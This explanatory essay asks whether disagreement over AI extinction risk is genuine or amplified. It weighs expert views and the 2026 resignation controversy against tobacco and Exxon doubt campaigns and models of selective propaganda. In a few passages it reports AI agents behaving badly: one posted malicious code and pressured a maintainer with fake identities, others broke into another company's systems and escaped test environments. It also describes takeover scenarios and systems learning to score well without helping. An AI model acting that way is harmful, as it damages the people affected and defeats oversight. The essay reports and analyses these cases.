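# Is the dispute over AI extinction risk a genuine scientific disagreement or amplified doubt?

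## What do AI scientists disagree about, and how is the split explained?

AI scientists disagree about extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Several companies now openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Some of the scientists who founded the modern field think such a system could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world away from people, while others of similar standing think this is fantasy. Observers also disagree about why this dispute exists. Some see an ordinary scientific disagreement, and others think money has amplified one side of it.

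The best-known form of the claim is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. It reads, in part, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. The leaders of Meta, another large AI developer, had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

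People who argue over the 2023 sentence tend to confuse whether the risk exists, how large it is, and whether it deserves priority. It is easy to agree that the risk exists, since even someone who puts the chance at one in a million does. Agreeing on priority is much harder, and priority doesn't follow from size alone. Suppose two people both put the chance at 1 percent. One multiplies by eight billion lives, gets an expected loss of 80 million, and wants emergency measures. The other thinks the 1 percent is an unsupported guess and wants governments to work on harms they can already measure. The 2023 sentence is a claim about priority. It contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, which is presumably part of why so many people could sign it.

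Published estimates of the risk are hard to compare because they describe different events over different periods. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hinton sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, with no date attached. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Other researchers give estimates for the next decade or the next year. Axios also reported that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) (slang for any such estimate) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A number used this way is very different from an aircraft's failure rate, although the public interprets it roughly that way.

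### Where the main figures stand

Concerned researchers think extinction risk deserves priority now, while skeptics think it is negligible, too speculative to act on, or a distraction. The small group that made modern AI possible is also divided. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. By October 2026, LeCun was the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

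Hinton restated his view in Toronto in November 2026, at the second annual Hinton Lectures, a public series he hosts. He said that for most of his career, he and his colleagues had assumed that neural networks smarter than people would be a good thing. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument that intelligence and wanting what people want are separate properties, so making a system smarter does not by itself make it share human goals. Hinton also doubts that supervision, the usual remedy, would work. He compares a person supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and adds that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

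The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His worry begins with that method, because a system trained on ratings learns to score well, and it can score well without helping. As an example, he described a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project and then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

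Christiano's forecast is unusually near and high. He told the Toronto audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and that if development goes on as fast as possible the odds are "something like a coin flip". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but the definition doesn't require it. A few days later, in a podcast interview summarized in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for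 OpenAI's board. He also wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and he admits that few people share that view.

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. LeCun blamed bad engineering. He told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that better design would have prevented all of it. Amodei concluded from the same attack that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Both accept that the break-in happened, but they disagree about whether it was a fault in one company's precautions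 or an early sign of a danger that precautions won't contain.

Other prominent skeptics don't all share LeCun's position. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, dismisses the warnings as science fiction and as publicity meant to shape regulation. According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), he told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will transform society, but expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They regard catastrophe from runaway AI as too speculative to build policy on and would rather make society more resilient in general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects extinction by 2030 outright, but insists that AI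 is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real.

### The warning of September 2026

Most people first heard of this dispute in the week after September 8, 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that both companies had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems.

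Coxon's former colleagues then agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, claimed in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they generally are. In *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Constantin (2026) also counted researchers at OpenAI among Coxon's public supporters.

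Coxon anticipated the obvious suspicion and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". His claim has some support, because he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, when they take six to vest, as he explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he still held equity in OpenAI, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared what the pressure to race would do later. Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon was well placed to testify to what people inside the two companies think, but much less so to know whether they are correct, which seems right. Marcus also defended him against online attacks, including an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative.

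The US government's response was hostile. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a defense conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about lost jobs and the destruction of humanity. He thought the free market and cooperation between industry and government could deal with the harms. Michael was not neutral, because he had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models. After those talks collapsed earlier in the year, the Pentagon declared the company a threat to the supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports both his remarks and the dispute.

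Four days later President Donald Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and blamed calls for limits on a "SICK conspiracy" that he said only China was happy about. By then Amodei had published an essay asking for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed it. Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview that day, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

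### Four explanations of the split

Almost everyone in that episode had an explanation for why the other side believed what it did. People offer four such explanations, and three of them involve amplification, which means making a view look more common or better supported among researchers than it is.

The disagreement may reflect real uncertainty. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can test one, and competent people who start from different assumptions will interpret the same limited evidence differently, as LeCun and Amodei did with the July attack. If so, the dispute is genuine and would be about as large even if nobody had money or publicity at stake.

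Some observers suspect that companies amplify doubt, as the tobacco industry did when it promoted favorable independent research, and paid for more, to make a settled question look open. Companies do have a motive. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train their models on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described the risks as overblown. On the Monday of Trump's posts, technology investors sold shares at the prospect of a slower build-out. But to establish amplification, a critic would also have to show that companies fund, promote or select skeptics in a way that makes them seem more numerous or better supported than they are.

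Some critics make the opposite charge, that money amplifies concern about extinction rather than doubt. One version blames the AI companies themselves. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favor them as the dominant firms. The second accusation is of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. Ng's remark about publicity is a similar criticism, and Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. The timing of Hubinger's post, weeks before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, added to the suspicion. But LeCun and Trump question whether such warnings serve the companies' interests. LeCun, who dismisses the warnings, calls them "the worst marketing campaign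 you can possibly imagine", and Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

In the other version, the money comes from donors. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. LeCun more narrowly blames effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. He points to Open Philanthropy, a large funder aligned with the movement and now called Coefficient Giving. Its cofounder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother, Dario Amodei, denies being an effective altruist.

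These explanations are compatible. A real disagreement can attract money on both sides, and a chipmaker may gain from doubt while a laboratory gains from fear. Views can also be amplified without anyone lying. Coxon gave up valuable shares, which is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but his sincerity has no bearing on whether 100 million people came away with an accurate idea of what AI researchers in general believe. Surveys of the field are a better guide to that than any viral post. People with a stake in the dispute can also be right. Michael's quarrel with Anthropic is a reason to check his argument about markets carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false. The same goes for Hubinger, whose employer was about to sell shares.

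Money and opinion can be linked through selection, which is funding or hiring people who already hold a view, or through influence, which is changing people's views after they receive the money. Suppose a donor gives grants to ten researchers who were already worried about extinction. None of them changes their mind or says anything insincere, but they now have time to write, students to train and conferences to speak at, so their view becomes more visible. A company that hires ten skeptics makes skepticism more visible in the same way. Selection can therefore amplify a view without corrupting anybody, whereas influence damages the experts' own judgment. It is impossible to tell the two apart from a list of who paid whom and who believes what.

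Marks's remark about seniority shows how hard these explanations can be to separate. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it from the start as the more safety-minded company, so worried people may have joined early and risen, which would be selection. Years among worried colleagues and a fortune in company shares may instead have made senior staff more worried, which would be influence. Or they may be more concerned because they see unreleased models and know something outsiders don't, in which case the pattern is evidence about the risk itself. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what senior staff believed before Anthropic hired them and what they saw afterwards.

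## How did tobacco and fossil fuel companies amplify doubt?

People who accuse AI companies of amplifying doubt usually compare them with cigarette makers. The comparison is useful because the cigarette makers' private papers became public, so historians can read what executives believed, whom they paid and why. Nobody outside the AI companies can yet learn the same about them. The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made comparisons with tobacco famous in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, which follows the industry's methods into later fights over acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* credits them, among others, with the idea that tobacco companies wrote a "playbook" for other industries.

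The tobacco and climate campaigns shared some people as well as methods. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, ran a medical research program for the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds and later chaired an institute that disputed global warming. Oreskes and Conway describe him and his allies as committed Cold War anticommunists who saw environmental regulation as a step toward socialism, and don't think they acted mainly for money. If they are right, industry money had much of its effect here by giving a platform to people who already distrusted regulators.

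### The cigarette companies' campaign

The evidence against smoking was already substantial when the tobacco industry's campaign began. Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and stronger studies followed in 1950. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met to find a way to deflect growing health worries, according to court records that The Washington Times (2009) describes. They turned to John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, who convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the plan was to create controversy among scientists by amplifying those who doubted the link between smoking and disease, partly by funding research.

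The tobacco companies published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" on January 4, 1954. It ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. The advertisement disputed the recent studies, told readers that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer, and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Half a century later, the companies' lawyers argued in court that these promises were not false when made and that the companies had kept them. The committee did fund real research, which partly supports that argument, but the companies could have kept a promise to fund research while choosing only projects that helped them.

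The private papers contain many such choices. Lisa Bero's chapter for the European Environment Agency, *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, describes how the industry's lawyers and executives helped pick which studies to fund. Law firms that represented the companies paid for research on how genes affect lung disease and how stress and low-protein diets affect health. Honest scientists could answer these reasonable questions correctly, but someone who hears mostly about genes and stress will conclude that cigarettes matter less than they do. Philosophers have since modeled this effect formally. Most of the projects never went through independent peer review. Philip Morris also considered whether a grant would make the company more credible.

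Companies held back unfavorable findings too. Lawyers at Brown & Williamson screened scientific reports from affiliated companies to keep them from people suing over smoking. In 1986 the company's counsel advised that its parent, British American Tobacco, should "cease producing information" abroad that would help plaintiffs.

The best-known document of the campaign is an internal Brown & Williamson memo from 1969. Its author wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Five years earlier, the US Surgeon General's committee had reviewed more than 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The company did not need to refute this conclusion because, as Bero explains, governments find it easier to act when experts agree. Research always leaves some uncertainty, so a company that wants to avoid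 regulation gains just by prolonging the argument.

The industry repeated the campaign when scientists began to study secondhand smoke. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, told the industry's trade association that its best defense was "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless. By February 1988 the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease, and the industry had scaled back its aim. According to notes from an industry meeting in London that month, Philip Morris proposed "to keep the controversy alive" with teams of scientists in key countries, organized by a national scientist and American lawyers.

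The tobacco industry could sometimes amplify doubt by exploiting misleading news coverage, without inventing any data. In June 1986, *The Times* of London reported on a study of lung cancer in nonsmokers under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger". The newspaper said the study involved over 12,000 people, but Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out in *Passive smoking* that it had data on only 47 married nonsmokers with lung cancer. The study's researchers estimated that marriage to a smoker multiplied the risk by about 1.1, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2.4, so the result was compatible with both no effect and more than a doubling of the risk. They had not lied, but the newspaper presented their inconclusive result as reassuring. Within three days, the Tobacco Advisory Council, an industry-funded body, was exploiting the report.

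Some of the tobacco industry's criticisms had merit. When the US Environmental Protection Agency drafted its assessment of secondhand smoke, tobacco companies attacked its choice of studies and its statistics. The agency accepted some of these points and revised the document. Bero thinks the criticism improved the assessment, but that the volume of comments probably delayed its release.

### Did industry ties predict what reviewers concluded?

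Individual memos could be unrepresentative. In a 1998 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero looked for a pattern across 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. Review articles summarize existing research, so these reviews mostly covered the same studies. Assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it, and Barnes and Bero then tested what predicted its conclusion.

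Barnes and Bero analyzed 106 reviews on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). After they adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year, industry ties were the only factor that predicted the conclusion. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. This is slightly wrong, because 88 is an odds ratio, and the percentages show that they were about seven times as likely. The estimate of 88 is also imprecise because only two of the reviews with industry ties found harm. Its plausible range is about 16 to 476, though even 16 would be a very large effect.

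The same numbers give a rough measure of amplification. Of all 106 reviews, 37 percent concluded "not harmful", but the share falls to 13 percent when reviews by industry-linked writers are excluded. Those writers therefore nearly tripled the apparent share of expert opinion that saw no harm, assuming that they would not have written such reviews anyway. Readers had little chance to correct for this, since three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them. Some of the doubt was presumably genuine, because the ten reviews that make up the 13 percent reached the industry's conclusion without any known tie to it.

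Even a correlation this strong doesn't establish whether the industry selected authors who already agreed with it or influenced what they wrote, but there was influence in at least one case. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes an industry-funded review whose conclusions about secondhand smoke shifted before publication. Academic authors can give way to their funders even if, as defenders of such funding say, they keep final approval of what they publish.

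Carefully checking the methods would not reliably have exposed the problem either. Bero reports that industry-sponsored research on drugs and other products tends to favor its sponsors but is not consistently lower in quality. The bias can come from which question a sponsor asks and which results it publishes. The pattern also continued after the fight over secondhand smoke. According to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes found that 95.1 percent of studies without financial conflicts of interest reported potential harm, compared with 7.7 percent of those with tobacco industry funding. The 7.7 percent figure is more striking because "potential harm" is a low standard to meet.

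### Exxon's projections and its public statements

The case against the oil industry rests partly on numerical climate predictions by Exxon's scientists, which are now old enough to check. Tobacco historians never had evidence of this kind. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by scientists at Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these, dated from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 global temperature projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic collaborators, and had taken the other four from outside research.

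Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They counted a projection as accurate if the gap between projected and observed warming was within statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) passed. But some of the 16 were high, middle and low versions of a single forecast, each with different assumptions about future carbon dioxide. When they counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83 percent) passed. The often-quoted range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these two ways of counting. They also ran a test that allowed for differences between assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels, and 75 percent passed under both ways of counting.

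The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for eighteen academic and government models from roughly the same period. This agreement seems more important than the projections' accuracy for judging the company's honesty. Executives in 1982 could have known that their own scientists and outside scientists were predicting much the same thing, even though they could not have known which forecasts would come true.

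In public the company gave a different impression. A 1988 internal memo set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The company's scientists did report uncertainty of about 21 percent either way in their projections, similar to that of independent researchers, but their range ruled out there being no human-caused warming. In the early 1980s they had estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

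Most of these statements exaggerated doubt about the science, but a few amplified a minority view. In a 2001 press release, ExxonMobil reminded readers that people in the 1970s had worried about global cooling. Three years later the Cato Institute, a think tank that ExxonMobil helped fund, published the claim that the "coolers" had the upper hand among scientists in that decade. Supran and colleagues cite a count of research papers from 1965 to 1977 in which only about 14 percent anticipated cooling. Exxon's management should have known better, because one of its scientists, James Black, had briefed it in 1977 on the prospect of a "super-interglacial", a period hotter than any in at least 150,000 years.

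Unlike Brown & Williamson, Exxon let its scientists publish much of what they knew. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers. Critics say the company's executives and advertisements then contradicted those scientists, an accusation ExxonMobil rejects. Two of the critics, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, have interests of their own. They have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell those companies' shares, and Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. These interests matter less because the result depends mainly on published temperatures and documents that anyone can read, rather than on the critics' judgment of the company's motives.

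### Were climate contrarians more visible than climate scientists?

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, tried to measure how much attention the doubters got, which the memos and projections don't show. They listed 386 "contrarians" drawn from speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science; people who were lead authors on a rival climate report produced with Heartland; and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate denial. They compared this group with the 386 most-cited climate scientists by searching for every name in about 100,000 media articles on climate change, published from 2000 to October 2016.

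The answer depended heavily on which people and which outlets they included:

| Comparison | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group, all media | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group with research publications, all media | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group with research publications, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

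Contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles than scientists, the finding that made headlines (top row). In mainstream outlets the two groups were almost level, and when Petersen and colleagues compared only people who had published research, the scientists led in those outlets by 38 percent. Non-scientists in smaller outlets and blogs therefore account for most of the contrarians' advantage. The published contrarians still got a lot of coverage for their standing in the field, since the scientists' papers had more than seven times as many citations.

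Critics attacked the sample almost immediately. Curry (2019), in *The latest travesty in ‘consensus enforcement’*, called it the worst paper she had ever seen in a reputable journal. Judith Curry is a climate scientist who is on the contrarian list herself, so she was hardly neutral, but several of her objections are good. The list mixes researchers with journalists and politicians. UC Merced's press release, *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows*, names Senator James Inhofe and Rex Tillerson among the contrarians. Politicians get into the news for many reasons, and Curry argued that a fair comparison would put Al Gore and Greta Thunberg on the other side. She also objected to relying on DeSmog, which she considers partisan, and pointed out that the list includes Scott Denning, a scientist who supports the consensus and had spoken at a Heartland conference to say so.

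Others objected to the list's purpose. Petersen and colleagues had urged journalists to give contrarians less attention, and the National Association of Scholars' *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist* treated this as a call for censorship. Two weeks after publication, *Author Correction* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) removed individuals' names from several figures.

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling's *Addendum* (2020) defends the main result but concedes some points. Eight people had qualified for both groups, some because of confusion between similar names and a few because they were highly cited scientists with contrarian associations. The study counted all eight as contrarians. The addendum calls the mixed makeup of the contrarian group the most significant limitation. It also acknowledges that merely showing contrarians to be more visible, or scientists to be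 more cited, would be "tautological" given how the study chose them. The contrarians came from a list of conference speakers and profiled deniers, which people get onto partly by being prominent, whereas a highly cited scientist may never speak to a reporter.

The study has other limits as a measure of amplification. It counted a mention even when the journalist dismissed the person. Its list of contrarians was meant to be fairly comprehensive, but its 386 scientists were a small fraction of a field of tens of thousands, so the totals can't be used to work out what share of all coverage went to contrarian views. It also did not trace anyone's visibility to company money. Petersen and colleagues suggest that journalists' habit of quoting both sides may explain the near-equal coverage in mainstream outlets. That habit could make a small minority look like half the field even without company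 money.

### Why the diagnosis is secure, and how long it took

The case against the tobacco companies rests on three findings rather than on media counts. Independent scientists had strong evidence of harm before most of the campaign took place, executives' private papers contradicted what they told the public, and reviewers' conclusions correlated with their ties to the industry. Each finding would be weaker alone. If the science had still been unsettled, the private papers would have shown dishonesty without settling the question, and the correlation could have arisen because companies hired people who were right. Philosophers have proposed more general criteria for telling manufactured disputes from genuine ones, but the evidence here is strong enough that the choice of criteria hardly matters.

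The evidence took decades to assemble. In May 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson documents to Stanton Glantz, an anti-smoking researcher in San Francisco. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research based on industry documents to 1995. Legal settlements in 1998, 44 years after the "Frank Statement", released millions more pages, and the national settlement that year also closed the industry's research bodies. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had violated racketeering law. She also barred them from rebuilding those bodies in another form, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes. Investigative journalists found the Exxon papers in 2015, 38 years after Black's briefing, and dozens of lawsuits by cities, counties and states followed.

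In 1970, a journalist who was suspicious of the cigarette companies had no memo to quote and no study like Barnes and Bero's. But the journalist could read the Surgeon General's report and see that the companies were disputing a well-supported finding. Bero points out that most industries have never had to release their papers as tobacco did. Outsiders looking at those industries, including AI, are still in roughly the same position as that journalist, and they depend even more on the strength of the independent evidence.

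## How can honest research be used to mislead policymakers?

In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasized studies favorable to the industry, many of them by independent scientists. The effect of this tactic alone is hard to judge, because smoking was popular and the companies also gave money to politicians. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to isolate that effect. In the model, a campaign can leave policymakers nearly certain of the opposite of what scientists believe, even if it never lies or pays a scientist.

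### Honest scientists and a selective messenger

Scientists in the model choose between two actions, such as an old treatment (A) and a new one (B). They all know that A works half the time. B works slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. Those who think B is probably better test it a fixed number of times each round, while the others use A and produce no new evidence. All of them share their results with some or all of their colleagues and revise their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A simulation ends when every scientist has given up on B or all are more than 99 percent sure that it is better.

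Policymakers run no tests. They listen to some of the scientists and start out doubtful, with an average confidence in B of 25 percent. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. The propagandist can't invent data or influence the scientists. Policymakers apply Bayes' rule correctly to everything they receive, but they treat the propagandist's results as a random sample. This assumption matters because a policymaker who knows how a messenger selects evidence can discount it.

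### A worked example

Suppose that 100 scientists each test B ten times, and that B really does work 55 percent of the time. The chance of exactly x successes in n trials, when each trial succeeds with probability p, is

n! / (x! (n − x)!) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

The binomial probabilities of zero to four successes, with n = 10 and p = 0.55, add up to 0.26. So about 26 of the 100 studies will make the better treatment look worse, even though nobody has made a mistake.

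| Result of a ten-trial study | Studies out of 100 | Average successes per study |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five successes | 26 | 3.5 |
| Exactly five | 23 | 5 |
| More than five | 50 | 6.8 |

A policymaker who reads all 100 studies sees about 550 successes and 450 failures. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, or about 1.2, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. A surplus of 100 makes even a doubtful policymaker practically certain that B is better. But the propagandist passes on only the 26 studies in the top row, which contain about 91 successes and 169 failures. A policymaker who sees only these thinks that B works 35 percent of the time, and one who began 25 percent confident that B is better ends up giving it less than one chance in ten million.

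Listening to a few scientists directly doesn't help much. In an average study, successes outnumber failures by only one, so ten unselected studies offset about ten of the propagandist's 78 surplus failures. The policymaker would need to hear from nearly 80 of the 100 scientists to break even. That number is high partly because it counts a study twice if both a scientist and the propagandist report it. If each study counted once, about 44 scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues reran their simulations this way and found a weaker propagandist but the same general pattern.

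Larger studies nearly eliminate the problem. If each scientist runs 1,000 trials instead of ten, the chance that a study shows fewer than 500 successes falls to about 0.07 percent. A propagandist who watches 100 such studies will usually find nothing to pass on.

### When the propagandist wins

The size of the real difference matters for the same reason. When B works 70 percent of the time, few studies give misleading results and policymakers tend to learn the truth. Medical research on people is easier to misuse because bodies vary a lot and many effects are small.

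Adding scientists to a field can make policymakers easier to mislead. Suppose a policymaker has time to listen to ten scientists. If the field grows from 20 scientists to 200, the policymaker still hears from ten, but the propagandist can choose from about 52 misleading ten-trial studies instead of five. In the simulations, growth doesn't always make things worse, because it also affects how quickly scientists reach agreement.

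Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war between scientists and a propagandist over a policymaker's confidence in the truth. On average, each round multiplies that confidence by two factors, one above 1 for the scientists and one below 1 for the propagandist. If the product is below 1, every further round of debate moves the policymaker away from the truth. Earlier work on similar models found that slow agreement often helps scientists by keeping them from settling too early on a wrong answer, but the same delay can harm the public when a propagandist is present.

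In another version of the model, the propagandist runs honest experiments and publishes only the convenient ones. The best strategy is then to split the work into tiny studies. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 trials could run 1,000 one-trial studies, publish only the roughly 450 failures, and make it look as if B had never worked. In this version, more independent scientists always help policymakers, because the propagandist doesn't use their results to mislead. But passing on other people's studies is often more effective for the propagandist, as well as cheaper and harder to discredit.

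The simulations show that the tactic could have worked without fraud or irrational policymakers, which makes the historians' account more plausible. They can't prove that this happened with tobacco.

### Journalists who report both sides

Journalists can unintentionally cause some of the same harm. From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who follows this rule. Each round, policymakers hear only two results chosen by the journalist, one that favors A and one that favors B.

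Policymakers still moved toward the truth whenever the scientists did, but often much more slowly than when the journalist shared two random results. Balanced reporting never left them better informed than random reporting did. In the ten-trial example, one study from the top row of the table and one from the bottom row contain an average of 10.3 successes in 20 trials, compared with 11 in two random studies. The surplus of successes over failures falls from 2 to about 0.5, so balanced reporting delivers about a quarter as much evidence as random reporting.

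### Choosing scientists instead of results

A sponsor can also choose which scientists to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) names this tactic industrial selection and illustrates it with a medical disaster. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the drugs could also make the heartbeats worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients lived, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs and judged them by counting irregular heartbeats, which took only days or weeks.

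Drug companies funded the quicker method. Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with them, so there is no sign that the money changed his mind. Winkle did change his mind after finding potentially deadly side effects, and the companies canceled his contracts. The researchers they kept funding published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method gradually became the field's default. In 1989 a randomized trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

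To check that this outcome didn't require unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 scientists whom money could not sway. Each had a fixed method, and some methods made a harmful drug look better than no treatment. A company paid scientists with such methods to run more trials. Scientists occasionally left the field, and newcomers copied the methods of the most productive scientists, as students copy their supervisors. Even modest funding made the community less likely to reach the right answer. The company had no effect when everyone used the same method, because it had no methods to choose between.

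In the simulation, public grants could make the bias worse. When a public agency rewarded the most productive scientists, it mostly gave more money to those whom the company had already made productive. Ignoring company-funded work fixed this, but a real agency would struggle to identify all such work.

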